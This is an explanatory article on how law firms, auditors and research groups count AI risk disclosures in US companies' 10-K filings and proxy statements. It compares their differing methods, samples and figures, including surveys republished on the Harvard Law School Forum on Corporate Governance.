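# Surveys of AI risk disclosure in SEC filings on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance

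## The filings, the Forum and what a survey counts

Companies publicly traded in the United States must publish an annual report on their business and its risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, sets the topics and makes the reports available in a free online database, EDGAR. Since 2023, law firms, auditors and research groups have counted how many companies mention artificial intelligence (AI) in these filings. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a website for lawyers, directors and academics, republishes a number of these surveys, often with advice to companies on what to write. The published percentages differ a good deal, partly because the surveys cover different companies and different parts of the filings, and use different definitions of disclosure.

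### The annual report and the proxy statement

Most US public companies must file a yearly report on Form 10-K, while foreign companies usually report on other forms. Every 10-K follows the same order of topics, which the SEC's investor education office explains in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*. Three sections of the 10-K matter most for AI.

Item 1, "Business", describes what the company sells, its subsidiaries and its markets. A company that sells AI software would say so here. Item 1A, "Risk Factors", lists the risks of investing in the company. In practice, companies say little there about how they manage those risks, so it is a poor place to look for a company's controls on its AI systems. Item 7, management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), gives management's explanation of the year's results and describes known trends or uncertainties that could materially affect them. "Material" means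 important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it in a decision. If spending on AI were reducing a company's profits, Item 7 would be the natural place to explain it.

A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its 10-K, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in it. SEC staff review every company's financial statements at least once every three years. However, the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of filings, and a survey of 10-Ks covers companies' own statements.

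Companies file the proxy statement separately from the 10-K, typically a month or two later. US public companies must hold an annual meeting at which shareholders elect directors and vote on other business, and they send out the proxy materials beforehand, as the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* explains. The 10-K form asks for directors' backgrounds, executive pay and the holdings of large shareholders, but most companies put this information in the proxy statement and refer readers to it. The proxy statement also describes how the board oversees risk. If a board has put one of its committees in charge of AI, that information may appear only in the proxy statement, where a search of 10-Ks alone would miss it.

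### What the rules require

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC rulebook that contains most disclosure requirements other than those for the financial statements, governs risk factors. Its current wording comes from the SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), which took effect on 9 November 2020. Companies must discuss the "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky; the earlier text asked for the "most significant" ones. They must group the risk factors under relevant headings, give each one a subcaption that describes the risk, and explain concisely how it affects the company. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them must put them at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the discussion exceeds 15 pages, the company must also supply a summary of no more than two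 pages near the front of the report.

The SEC wanted shorter and more specific risk factors, but risk sections got longer. In *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi reviewed 434 companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The average risk section grew from 12.2 pages before the amendments to 13.7 pages in their fourth year. The average company used five headings, often as vague as "business" or "operations", and 80 companies placed 20 or more risk factors under a single heading. Nearly a third had a "General Risk Factors" section, which Kingsley and colleagues describe as contrary to the SEC's advice. That description is a little harsh, because the SEC discourages generic risks but tells companies that include them to use exactly that caption.

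The SEC has adopted no AI-specific disclosure rules for public companies, as the law firm Mayer Brown confirmed in May 2026 in *Market Trends 2025/26*. What a company must disclose about AI depends on the general rules on materiality and the ban on misleading statements, which covers AI washing (overstating what a company's AI does or how much the company uses it). Each company therefore judges for itself whether AI belongs in its risk factors, and two similar companies can reach different answers without either breaking a rule.

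Some researchers want to narrow that discretion. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the SEC issue guidance on when an AI risk is material and that every 10-K include a section on AI. The SEC's leadership is moving in the opposite direction. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, complained in January 2026 that Regulation S-K had grown from the size of a gym locker to that of an AI data center (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). A month later, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, he and a senior SEC official called risk factors too long and too defensive and suggested a standardized set of baseline risks as one possible remedy. If that set included AI, counting the companies that mention it would become pointless.

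The SEC has since issued formal proposals on other parts of the system. Its May 2026 proposals would let companies report to investors twice a year instead of quarterly, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026). A November 2026 proposal would cut back the pay disclosures in proxy statements. It is not final, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) tells companies to prepare their 2027 proxy statements under the current rules.

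### Who writes the Forum's posts

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, founded the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2006. He directs the Harvard Law School Program on Corporate Governance, which operates the site, and two other Harvard programs co-sponsor it. By its own count, the Forum has published more than 10,000 posts by more than 5,000 contributors. According to the site's *About the HLS Forum on Corporate Governance*, the editors solicit most of the posts, the views belong only to the people who express them, and the sponsoring programs take no position on governance issues. The posts are not legal advice.

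A typical post opens with a note on its authors and their employers, followed by a sentence such as "This post is based on their recent Deloitte report." The text that follows summarizes or adapts something the authors' own organization has already published. Deloitte, the audit and consulting firm, has supplied a series of these posts, written with the business school of the University of Southern California. The series includes *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, 2023), the survey of 434 companies, and most recently *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026). The Forum treats officials' speeches the same way, and its version of Atkins's statement is "based on his recent remarks".

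Readers sometimes credit Harvard with studies they find on its website. In November 2025, *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), by four lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker, discussed a count of AI risks in S&P 500 filings and credited it to "The Conference Board and Harvard Law School". The Conference Board, a non-profit research group, had produced the report with a data analytics firm called ESGAUGE, and the Forum had only republished it. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) is the same article with the same credit. Morrison (2025), in *S&P 500 AI-Related Risk Factor Disclosure*, named only The Conference Board and ESGAUGE.

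It matters whether a survey is credited to the law school or to its actual authors, because many of the authors have something to sell to the companies in the sample and the law school does not. Deloitte sells audit and risk services. Its authors advise companies to connect their risk factors to their internal risk management, and call it a "leading practice" to have external advisers review any general risk factors. The Jones Walker article ends with an invitation to send questions to the firm's AI team. Outside the Forum, Bundschuh and Fassbach, who examined the AI disclosures of 26 companies, are an insurance broker and a lawyer specializing in directors' liability.

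A commercial interest is more likely to affect a survey's choice of headline figure and its advice to companies than the count itself. The filings are public, and anyone with the search terms could repeat the count. Surveys can also influence the filings they measure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that companies draft risk factors defensively and with their peers' disclosures in mind. A survey reporting that most large companies now mention AI gives the rest a reason to add a sentence, which the next survey will count.

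### What counts as a disclosure

The loosest threshold is any mention of AI in the 10-K, whether as a risk, a product or a tool. A stricter one is an AI-related risk factor, meaning a risk factor in Item 1A that discusses AI, even if its main subject is something else. The strictest is a stand-alone AI risk factor, which has AI as its subject and its own heading.

What a survey counts can change its result fourfold. Of the 434 companies that Kingsley and colleagues reviewed, 273 (63%) had at least one AI-related risk factor, but only a little over 15% had a stand-alone one. The gap is smaller between mentions anywhere in a filing and mentions in Item 1A. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, a Maastricht University study of about 7,000 filings a year, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) put mentions anywhere at 51% and mentions in Item 1A at 43% in the latest year.

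Surveys in the middle category are easy to overstate. A company can mention AI in Item 1A without declaring AI itself a material risk, but writers tend to treat any mention as such a declaration because Item 105 asks for material risks. Kingsley and colleagues do this themselves when they write that over 60% of the companies "believe they have material risks around AI". In their sample, AI appeared most often in a cybersecurity risk factor, often with a remark that hackers now have better tools. A company that writes this has judged cyberattacks to be material, but it may have no further view on AI.

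Some surveys measure changes in disclosure instead. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites the Autonomy Institute's finding that 380 of 503 S&P 500 filings had added or deepened AI risk language in 2025. A company that left a long AI risk factor unchanged from the year before would not be among the 380.

### Searching and reading

Most counts begin with a keyword search. The Maastricht team's list included "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake", and produced over 110,000 matches in five years of filings. The researchers read a random sample of 385 matches and found two that had nothing to do with AI, so false matches are rare. They did not measure how many mentions of AI the search missed. It would miss a company that writes only of "predictive algorithms", for example.

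The list also determines what a survey counts as AI. The Conference Board's definition includes robotics and automation, as Fortune (2025) reported, but neither word is on the Maastricht list. One survey could therefore count a warning about malfunctioning warehouse robots that the other would miss.

Someone has to read a sentence to know what it is about; a keyword search is not enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took 495 AI-related sentences from the risk factors of 50 companies and discarded 51 because they were section headers or vague remarks that contained no risk. Two researchers then independently labelled the rest as legal, competitive, reputational or societal risks. Their raw agreement ranged from 82% for competitive risks to 95.5% for reputational ones.

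Raw agreement overstates how reliably people apply a rare label, since two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for reputational risks and 0.60 for competitive ones, so even careful readers differ noticeably over whether a sentence describes a competitive risk. Few industry surveys allow such a check. The Maastricht team compared five of them and judged four opaque about their methods and the fifth, Deloitte's, partly transparent.

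### Which companies, and which year

The S&P 100 consists of very large companies in the S&P 500. The Fortune 100 ranks US companies by revenue, and a few of its members have no public shares. The Russell 3000 also includes much smaller listed companies. The Maastricht study covered every 10-K filer, including investment funds with little reason to discuss AI. Larger companies are more likely to mention AI. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) reports that 85% of the Fortune 100 included it in their risk factors in 2025, compared with nearly three quarters of the S&P 500.

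Even surveys of the same index may exclude different members. Deloitte's survey covered the 434 companies that had filed four annual reports between 9 November 2020 and 23 April 2024. This excluded Microsoft, an important company for a survey about AI, because its fiscal year ends in June and it files in the summer, so it filed only three reports in that window.

Surveys also label years differently. A company whose fiscal year ends in December 2024 files its 10-K in early 2025. The Conference Board labels that document 2025, the year it was filed. The Maastricht study and Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) label it 2024, the year it covers. Confusing the two can cause a large error because the numbers are rising so fast. In the Maastricht data, the share of companies mentioning AI anywhere rose by almost 16 percentage points between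 2023 and 2024.

### One filing, several scores

Suppose that Alder Pump, a fictional manufacturer in the S&P 500, files its 10-K for 2024 in February 2025. In Item 1, the company says it uses machine learning to predict when its pumps need servicing. One of the 30 risk factors in Item 1A, on cyberattacks, warns that criminals may use AI to write more convincing emails. Item 7 doesn't mention AI. In April, the company files a proxy statement saying that the audit committee oversees its use of AI.

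| What the survey looks for | Alder's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI mention anywhere in the 10-K | Yes | Items 1 and 1A both contain a keyword |
| AI-related risk factor | Yes | The cyberattack risk factor refers to AI |
| Stand-alone AI risk factor | No | No risk factor has AI as its own subject |
| New or expanded AI risk language | Depends | Yes only if the previous 10-K lacked the warning or had a weaker one |
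| Risk from the company's own use of AI | No | The only AI risk in the filing comes from criminals |
| Board oversight of AI | No, in a search of 10-Ks | The statement is in the proxy statement |

The Conference Board would count Alder under 2025, while the Maastricht team would count it under 2024. A headline about companies that "flag AI as a material risk" would probably cover Alder because of a sentence about phishing.

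## AI in risk factors: growth since 2023 and the risks named

The share of S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from less than one in five in 2023 to more than four in five by the end of 2025. The surveys all show a steep rise, but they differ on the share in each year and on which AI risks companies name most often.

The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges made the earliest of these counts, an "informal survey" of filings from January to October 2023, reported in *SEC Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2023). For Deloitte, Kingsley and colleagues searched the next season's 10-Ks. The Conference Board and ESGAUGE tracked disclosures by S&P 500 companies over three filing years. The Conference Board published the results first in *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* and later, with newer data, in *In the S&P 500, Disclosure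 of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

Two more law firms, O'Melveny and Skadden, published figures for "large companies" in 2025 without defining the group. Ervine (2025) summarized O'Melveny's review in *2025 Risk Factor Hot Topics*, and Skadden's figures appear in a January 2026 Forum post by Breheny, Fox and Griffin, *Matters To Consider for the 2026 Annual Meeting and Reporting Season*.

| Survey | Companies | 10-Ks covered | What it counted | Share |
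|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | S&P 500; Russell 3000 | Filed January to October 2023 | AI "discussed or mentioned" in risk factors | 18%; 12% |
| Kingsley and colleagues | 434 of the S&P 500 | Filed 8 November 2023 to 23 April 2024 | AI-related risk in at least one risk factor | 63% |
| The Conference Board, first report | S&P 500 | Filed 2023; 2024; 2025 up to 15 August | At least one material AI risk | 12%; 58%; 72% |
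| The Conference Board, second report | S&P 500 | Filed 2025, data as of December | AI disclosed as a risk | 83% |
| Ervine, on O'Melveny | "Large companies" | Filed 2025 | AI risks mentioned | 86% |
| Breheny and colleagues | "Large companies" | 2025 | AI-related risks included | 87% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All 10-K filers | Fiscal 2020; fiscal 2024 | AI keyword in Item 1A | 4%; 43% |

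The Forum carried three of these reports: Deloitte's, Skadden's and the first of The Conference Board's. The Conference Board report appears in the Forum's October 2025 archive, in a post by Matteo Tonello of The Conference Board (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). The Forum does not appear to have republished the other four.

### The companies that Deloitte left out

For the 2024 season, Kingsley and colleagues put the share of companies mentioning an AI risk at 63%, and The Conference Board put it at 58%. The difference could arise because Deloitte's filing requirement excluded roughly 66 S&P 500 companies. If none of those companies mentioned an AI risk, the share for the whole index would be 273 out of 500, or 55%. If all of them did, it would be 339 out of 500, or 68%. The Conference Board's 58% is within that range, so both surveys could be right.

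The omitted companies would have to be unusual, though. A share of 58% means 290 companies, which makes $x$ equal to 17. Only about a quarter of the omitted companies would then have mentioned an AI risk, compared with 63% of the others. There is no obvious reason for the share to be so low in a group that includes Microsoft.

The Conference Board probably applied a stricter test as well. It counted companies that disclosed a material AI risk, while Deloitte counted any company that discussed an AI-related risk in a risk factor. The Conference Board's figure for 2023 was also lower, at 12% compared with 18% under Weil's looser test. The Conference Board's definition of AI includes robotics and automation, so a narrow definition can't explain the difference.

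### From 72% to 83%

The Conference Board's 72% figure, published in October 2025, and its 83% figure, published in April 2026, both describe 10-Ks filed in 2025, so the difference between them does not measure six months of growth. The first covers filings through 15 August, while the second uses data as of December and therefore includes companies whose fiscal years end in summer or early autumn.

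These late filers could account for the whole difference if the 72% is a share of the S&P 500, as the press release says. In that case, 360 companies had disclosed an AI risk by mid-August and 415 by December, an increase of 55. There are probably enough late filers to explain that increase, since about 30% of companies in the Fortune 500, a similar group, do not use the calendar year as their fiscal year, according to Deloitte's *Disclosure Trends From the 2025 Reporting Season*.

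However, the Journal of Accountancy (2025) described the same figure as 72% of "reporting companies", meaning those that had already filed. On this reading, late filers cannot explain the jump to 83%. Even if every late filer disclosed an AI risk, at least 197 of the 500 companies would need to have filed after mid-August. That is far too many, because Kingsley and Jaconi reviewed 427 S&P 500 companies that had filed between November 2024 and 9 May 2025, and only a minority of those filings can date from 2024.

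If the Journal of Accountancy is right, The Conference Board must have changed something else, such as its threshold or its coding. The wording did loosen slightly, from "at least one material AI risk" to "AI as a risk". But both reports give 12% for 2023, and a looser threshold should have raised that figure too, unless The Conference Board reused the earlier figure. The first reading is simpler and probably correct. If so, 83% should be compared with 58% for 2024, and the increase in 2025 was 25 percentage points instead of 14.

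### Skadden's 87%

Breheny and colleagues give the highest figure, writing that 87% of large companies included AI-related risks in their 2025 10-Ks and that nearly 30% had a stand-alone AI risk factor. This figure is also the hardest to trace, because the footnote they cite, number 9, is missing from the Forum's list of notes. Footnote 7 is missing too. In Skadden's own edition of the memorandum (2025), footnote 7 reads only "Id.", meaning "same source as the previous note". The Forum's copy may be missing all notes of this kind.

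If so, the source would be the April 2025 Deloitte report on the Fortune 500 cited in footnote 8. But Breheny and colleagues also cite that report for the statement that 84% of the Fortune 500 discuss AI somewhere in their annual reports. The share that discuss it in the risk factors, which are part of the annual report, cannot be larger than that.

One possible explanation is that Skadden's 87% covers only the companies that mention AI at all. In the following year's edition, Deloitte explains that it calculates its breakdown by section this way. If Skadden took the figure from such a breakdown, the share of the whole Fortune 500 would be 87% of 84%, or about 73%. The figure could also come from O'Melveny's review, which uses the same phrase for the same year and reports 86%. Because neither link is certain, the 87% should stay out of any trend line for the S&P 500. So should the stand-alone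 figure, which is almost double Deloitte's 15% but may describe a different set of companies.

### The rest of the market

Outside the S&P 500, a smaller share of companies mention AI risks, but that share has grown about as fast. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found AI in the risk factors of 4% of filings for fiscal 2020 and 43% for fiscal 2024. The 2024 share was seven times the 2022 share, which was therefore about 6%. The Conference Board's figure for the S&P 500 rose six- or sevenfold, depending on the cut-off, over the corresponding filing years, 2023 to 2025. The growth rates are similar even though the two groups used different keywords, samples and thresholds.

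The largest companies reacted first, and the others followed over two years. The S&P 500 figure made most of its rise in a single filing season, from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024. Across all filers, the share mentioning AI anywhere in the 10-K rose in two almost equal steps, from 19% to 35% to 51%.

The number of AI mentions in risk factors rose by more than 950% between fiscal 2022 and 2024, to about ten and a half times the starting level. The share of companies mentioning AI risks rose only sevenfold, so those companies mentioned them about 50% more often, on average, than before.

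Many of the companies that have started disclosing AI risks do not sell AI. In fiscal 2024, 26% of all filers mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their description of the business, and only 7% did the reverse. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI risks rose from 14 to 63 in the financial sector, from 8 to 48 in industrials and from 5 to 47 in health care, some of the sharpest increases The Conference Board found. In early 2024, over 90% of the communication services companies in Deloitte's sample mentioned AI risks, compared with less than 40% of the energy companies.

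### Filings from 2026

The Forum's Deloitte series does not repeat its AI count. Its February 2026 post, by Kingsley and Jaconi, covers length, headings and quarterly updates. Its findings suggest that annual reports are the right place to look for changes. Of the 427 companies, 333 reported no changes to their risk factors in the first quarterly report after 2 April 2025, and most of the others made changes in response to trade policy.

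Deloitte's separate review of the Fortune 500 comes closest to a survey of 2026 filings. Deloitte labels its latest group "2025", but the group covers filings from 4 March 2025 to 2 March 2026. Most of these 10-Ks date from early 2026, because about 70% of the companies have calendar fiscal years and had filed by the closing date. Deloitte found that the risk factors were becoming more specific about law. Companies described the cost of complying with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and with federal and state requirements, as well as possible penalties. More companies also expected AI-enabled cyberattacks to increase. Others warned that AI could disrupt their markets or that their own AI plans could go wrong.

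Most large companies already mention AI risks, so the percentage that do so can't rise much further. In later surveys, the kinds of risk companies describe will be more informative than that percentage.

### Which risks companies name

Weil's examples from 2023 already include most of the risks companies name now: new regulation, faster competitors, faulty systems, cyberattacks and dependence on outside AI suppliers. Only "a few" companies raised ethical issues. Most companies added AI to existing risk factors, and the stand-alone AI risk factors came mainly from technology companies.

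The two surveys that put numbers on these risks for the S&P 500 produced very different rankings.

| Risk | Kingsley and colleagues, 2024 season | The Conference Board, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Over 40% | 20% |
| Failure to innovate with AI | Over 30% | No separate total |
| Losing market share to competitors | Over 30% | No separate total |
| AI laws and regulation | Nearly 30% | 41 companies on evolving regulation, 12 on compliance and enforcement |
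| Reputation | About 25% | 38% |
| Flawed or biased AI | 20% | No separate total |
| Intellectual property | Over 17% | 24 companies |

Deloitte ranks cybersecurity first and reputation fifth, while The Conference Board ranks reputation first and puts cybersecurity at 20%, half of Deloitte's level. The Conference Board also found 20% for cybersecurity in 2024, when Deloitte found over 40%, so a change in companies' worries over the intervening year doesn't explain the cybersecurity gap.

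A third count supports Deloitte's higher figure. *S&P 500's Automation Anxieties* (Greaves, 2025), written for the Autonomy Institute, a British research group, compares each company's latest annual report with the previous one. It counts 178 companies that added or expanded a warning about malicious actors using AI. This is more than a third of the index, even though the count excludes companies that left an old warning unchanged. The Conference Board lists only 40 companies under "AI-amplified cyber risk", its category for the same kind of warning.

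The Conference Board's figures for regulation are low in the same way. It lists 41 companies under evolving regulation, while Greaves, in *Their capital at risk*, found 67 that cited risks from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act alone. The Conference Board can't have counted every company that mentions these subjects.

The Conference Board seems to have assigned most companies to one main theme, while Deloitte recorded every theme it found. Deloitte's percentages, including two smaller categories for privacy law and ethics, add up to about 220%. Since 63% of the companies mentioned AI risks, each of those companies appears in about three and a half categories on average. The Conference Board's figures for reputation, cybersecurity, law and its "emerging" risks add up to about 79%, for 72% of companies, so each company appears in little more than one category on average. The true number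 may be somewhat higher if the press release leaves out smaller subcategories.

Sorting disclosures by main theme favors reputation, because almost any failure can damage it. The Conference Board's reputational risk category includes 45 companies worried about AI projects that disappoint, 42 worried about mistakes in front of customers and 24 worried about privacy. *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) adds invented answers, bias and competitive threats to the list. Deloitte had separate categories for competition, flawed systems and privacy law. A warning that a biased hiring tool could embarrass the company might therefore count as reputational in The Conference Board's survey, and as both a flaw and a reputational risk in Deloitte's.

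Suppose a bank writes that criminals could use AI to steal customer data, "which could harm our reputation". This would count as a cybersecurity risk under Deloitte's method, and perhaps also as a reputational one. A coder who has to pick a single theme might choose either, and the bank would be left out of the total for the other.

So classification explains most of the difference on cybersecurity. It explains less of the difference on reputation, where some of the rise from 25% to 38% may be real because more companies were disclosing AI risks by 2025. Two other results also suggest that reputation is not companies' chief concern. In the 50 companies whose filings Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely, legal risks averaged 11 sentences per filing, competitive risks 8 and reputational risks only 2. The Conference Board asked 130 executives for its 2026 report, and 58% named cybersecurity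 and data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company, followed by privacy, implementation and legal liability.

Lee and colleagues based their advice to companies on the ranking of reputational risk, under the heading "An Obsession with Reputational Risk". The Conference Board's choice of categories may explain much of that ranking.

### Rare admissions

Greaves's comparison is useful for tracking individual risks because he applied the same method to both years. Between the 2024 and 2025 reports, the number of companies citing biased AI rose from 70 to 146, and the number citing the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act rose from 21 to 67. Another 57 companies added or expanded a warning that AI might fail to deliver the expected benefits or returns.

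Even fewer companies acknowledged their own limits. Only 11 of the 434 companies in Deloitte's sample wrote that their risk management programs might be unable to mitigate AI risks, and nine of those were in the financial sector. Financial companies often warn that their risk management could fail, so many could add AI to an existing warning. Their larger share doesn't necessarily mean that they have weaker controls. Only 12 companies mentioned the risk of failing to attract or keep employees with AI skills, even though 60% of the finance chiefs in a separate Deloitte survey called hiring such people very or extremely important.

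The Maastricht researchers found one unusually direct statement. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, told investors that neither its manager nor the businesses it owns could fully check how AI systems turn inputs into outputs. The largest technology companies more often attributed such problems to outside causes, such as faulty outside data or customers who misuse their models.

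Some prominent public concerns about AI hardly appear in the filings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 50 filings and found nothing about AI displacing workers, harming the environment or developing dangerous capabilities. Greaves also found that companies rarely mentioned risks to jobs, though ten utilities had added references to AI's growing demand for energy, which directly affects their business. Item 105 covers risks to the company and its investors, so a company can leave out harm to other people unless it expects the harm to cost it money.

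## AI in the rest of the annual report and in proxy statements

In 2023, more than 40% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI somewhere in their 10-Ks, but only 18% did so in the risk factors, Weil found (Morrison, 2023, *AI Disclosure Benchmarking*). About 7% mentioned it in MD&A and about 6% in the notes to the financial statements.

The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents audit firms, counted 359 S&P 500 companies (72%) that mentioned AI anywhere in their 10-Ks for fiscal 2023 and 448 (90%) for fiscal 2024. The filings Weil surveyed mostly covered fiscal 2022, so the share rose from just over 40% to 90% in two years. The Conference Board, which like CAQ used data from ESGAUGE, found AI risks in 83% of S&P 500 companies' 2025 filings, so few large companies now mention AI without also naming a risk.

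### Business, MD&A and the notes

In both years of CAQ's count, AI appeared most often in Item 1A (risk factors) and Item 1 (business). Item 1A also had the largest increase in mentions, followed by Item 1 and Item 7 (MD&A). Mentions also rose in the financial statements and in Item 1C (cybersecurity). A few companies mentioned AI under legal proceedings, properties or executive pay.

Skadden writes that companies now "routinely" discuss AI in the Business section, and that 42% of the Fortune 500's AI disclosures appear there. The 42% comes from the same Deloitte study as Skadden's 84% for AI anywhere in the annual report. That study also appeared on the Forum, in *Disclosure Trends From the 2024 Reporting Season* (Mazor, Rand and colleagues, 2025). It covered 10-Ks filed between March 2024 and March 2025 and found AI mostly in the risk factors, as Morrison (2025) reported in *Form 10-K Disclosure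 Benchmarking*. If the 42%, like Deloitte's later figures, is a share of the companies that mention AI, only about 35% of the Fortune 500 discussed AI in the Business section, which is too few to call the practice routine.

In the Business section, companies describe how they have built AI into their products or internal operations and discuss AI regulation in the US and the EU. In MD&A they write about buying AI companies, investing in AI products and improving their operations or infrastructure with AI, according to Ervine (2025), in *Hot Topics & Form 10-K*. Some also describe how they manage AI risks.

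Companies are slower to discuss AI in MD&A than in risk factors. A risk factor can describe something that may never happen, while MD&A covers actual results and known trends. Skadden also reports that SEC staff comments on MD&A have asked companies to identify and quantify each factor that materially affected their results. A company that credits AI with lower costs should therefore expect to be asked how much it saved.

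Alder Pump, the fictional manufacturer, could warn about AI-written phishing emails without having received one. It would have reason to discuss AI in MD&A only if its servicing software had saved or cost it enough money to affect the year's profit. This probably explains why the few companies that mentioned AI in their MD&A in 2023 were mainly in technology and financial services.

Mentions of AI in the financial statements rose by more than 50% in CAQ's latest year, though the figure counts mentions rather than companies and 2023 levels were low. The largest increases were in notes on acquisitions, the description of the business and accounting policies. These mentions are rarer than those in risk factors but can be more informative for investors, because auditors examine the notes and do not audit Items 1, 1A or 7. The notes can also include the price a company paid for an AI business,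 which is a firmer fact than its plans for the technology.

### What the largest companies tell shareholders

Weil also found mentions of AI in the proxy statements of more than 30% of S&P 500 companies in 2023. They appeared in letters to shareholders and in discussions of directors' qualifications, risk oversight and executive pay.

The accounting firm EY has since followed these disclosures at the largest companies. It examined the 80 companies in the Fortune 100 that had filed both a 10-K and a proxy statement by 31 July 2025. Niemann reported the results on the Forum in October 2025, and EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) contains the full data.

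| What the company disclosed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the proxy statement's section on risk oversight | 16% | 48% |
| At least one board committee in charge of AI | 11% | 40% |
| – the audit committee | 8% | 21% |
| – another committee | 8% | 25% |
| AI in director qualifications | 26% | 44% |
| – in at least one director's biography | 23% | 35% |
| – as expertise the board seeks | 8% | 15% |
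| AI frameworks, principles or guidelines | 11% | 25% |
| AI as a consideration in executive pay | 25% | 31% |
| AI in any risk factor | 69% | 89% |
| Stand-alone AI risk factor | 14% | 36% |

Some of these categories are broad. The 48% includes companies that list AI among many risks the board oversees, along with a few that devote a subsection to it. The 44% includes boards that say they want AI expertise without naming anyone who has it. Only 35% cited AI in a director's biography.

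EY writes that companies usually make the audit committee responsible for AI. The audit committee was the most common single choice, but slightly more companies named a different committee, and about five named both. The other committees tended to describe their work on AI in more detail and were more likely to have it written into their charters.

In 2024, more of these companies considered AI when setting executives' pay than had put a board committee in charge of AI. By 2025, the opposite was true.

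Skadden's January 2026 post repeats the figures for risk oversight and director qualifications and credits EY, so the figures in the two Forum posts come from the same study.

### Glass Lewis on the S&P 100

In March 2026 the Forum published *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, a review of the S&P 100's 2025 proxy statements by Wenger, an analyst at Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends how investors should vote at shareholder meetings. The review found that 54% of the companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI. Of those, 63% gave the job to a specific committee and 37% to the full board. About 34% of the S&P 100 therefore named a committee, reasonably close to EY's 40%.

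Wenger also found that 45% of companies had an AI policy or clearly described the principles governing their use of AI, but only 28% disclosed both a policy and board oversight. Having a policy was only loosely connected to disclosing oversight. About half of the companies that disclosed oversight also had a policy, compared with 37% of those that did not disclose it.

Wenger then compared three companies. Meta assigned AI to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee and described AI risks in its 10-K, but disclosed nothing about its directors' AI skills or training. Citigroup's Technology Committee reviews the bank's policies on generative AI. The bank said its directors receive AI training, and its 10-K warned in some detail about fraud. Lockheed Martin's full board keeps primary responsibility, while three committees handle AI in finance, in classified programs and in ethics training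 for developers. Of the three companies, only Lockheed Martin identified directors with AI expertise.

Lockheed ranks best in the comparison, and Wenger suggests that its disclosures may have helped it avoid AI-related shareholder proposals, several of which appeared on Meta's ballot. Three companies are too few to show this. The proxy adviser ISS (Institutional Shareholder Services) has found that shareholders file such proposals mainly at large technology and e-commerce companies, so a defense contractor might have avoided them whatever it disclosed.

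### Why ISS found only 8%

ISS reported a far lower figure than Glass Lewis. Its *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), published on its own website, covers 3,048 companies in the Russell 3000 and the S&P 500. Only 245 of them (8%) disclosed board-level oversight of AI, and 275 (9%) disclosed an AI policy.

Company size could explain the whole difference between 54% of the very largest companies and 8% of the market. If the 245 companies include all 54 that Glass Lewis counted, then 191 of the other 2,948 disclosed oversight, or 6.5%.

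Glass Lewis's own data on AI policies show a similarly steep drop. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, a Forum post by Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026), reports that about 15% of companies in the Russell 1000, roughly the thousand largest US companies, had an AI policy in 2025. Since that average includes the S&P 100, where the share was 45%, the share among the remaining 900 or so would be about 12%. Glass Lewis collected both figures, so a difference in definition is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

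Counts of board oversight probably still depend on how oversight is defined. Glass Lewis counted Citigroup, whose proxy statement says that the Technology Committee "reviews trends" including AI. A stricter definition might require a statement that the committee oversees AI risk. According to BCLP's *ISS identifies early trends in 2026 proxy season* (2026), ISS put the share of S&P 500 companies "explicitly identifying" AI as a board oversight issue at 3.2% in 2023 and more than 20% in 2025. The word "explicitly" suggests that ISS used a fairly strict definition.

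ISS's claim about sectors is weaker. ISS calls oversight "highly concentrated" because five sectors, including financials and health care, account for nearly 75% of the companies that disclose it. But ISS does not say what share of all 3,048 companies belong to those sectors, which are large. InvestorDaily's *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability* reports figures from ISS-Corporate, a related business that serves companies. Only about 5% of financial and health care companies in those figures disclosed board oversight of AI, among the lowest rates of any sector. The two sectors can still account for many of the 245 companies because they contain so many companies overall.

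### The 2026 proxy season

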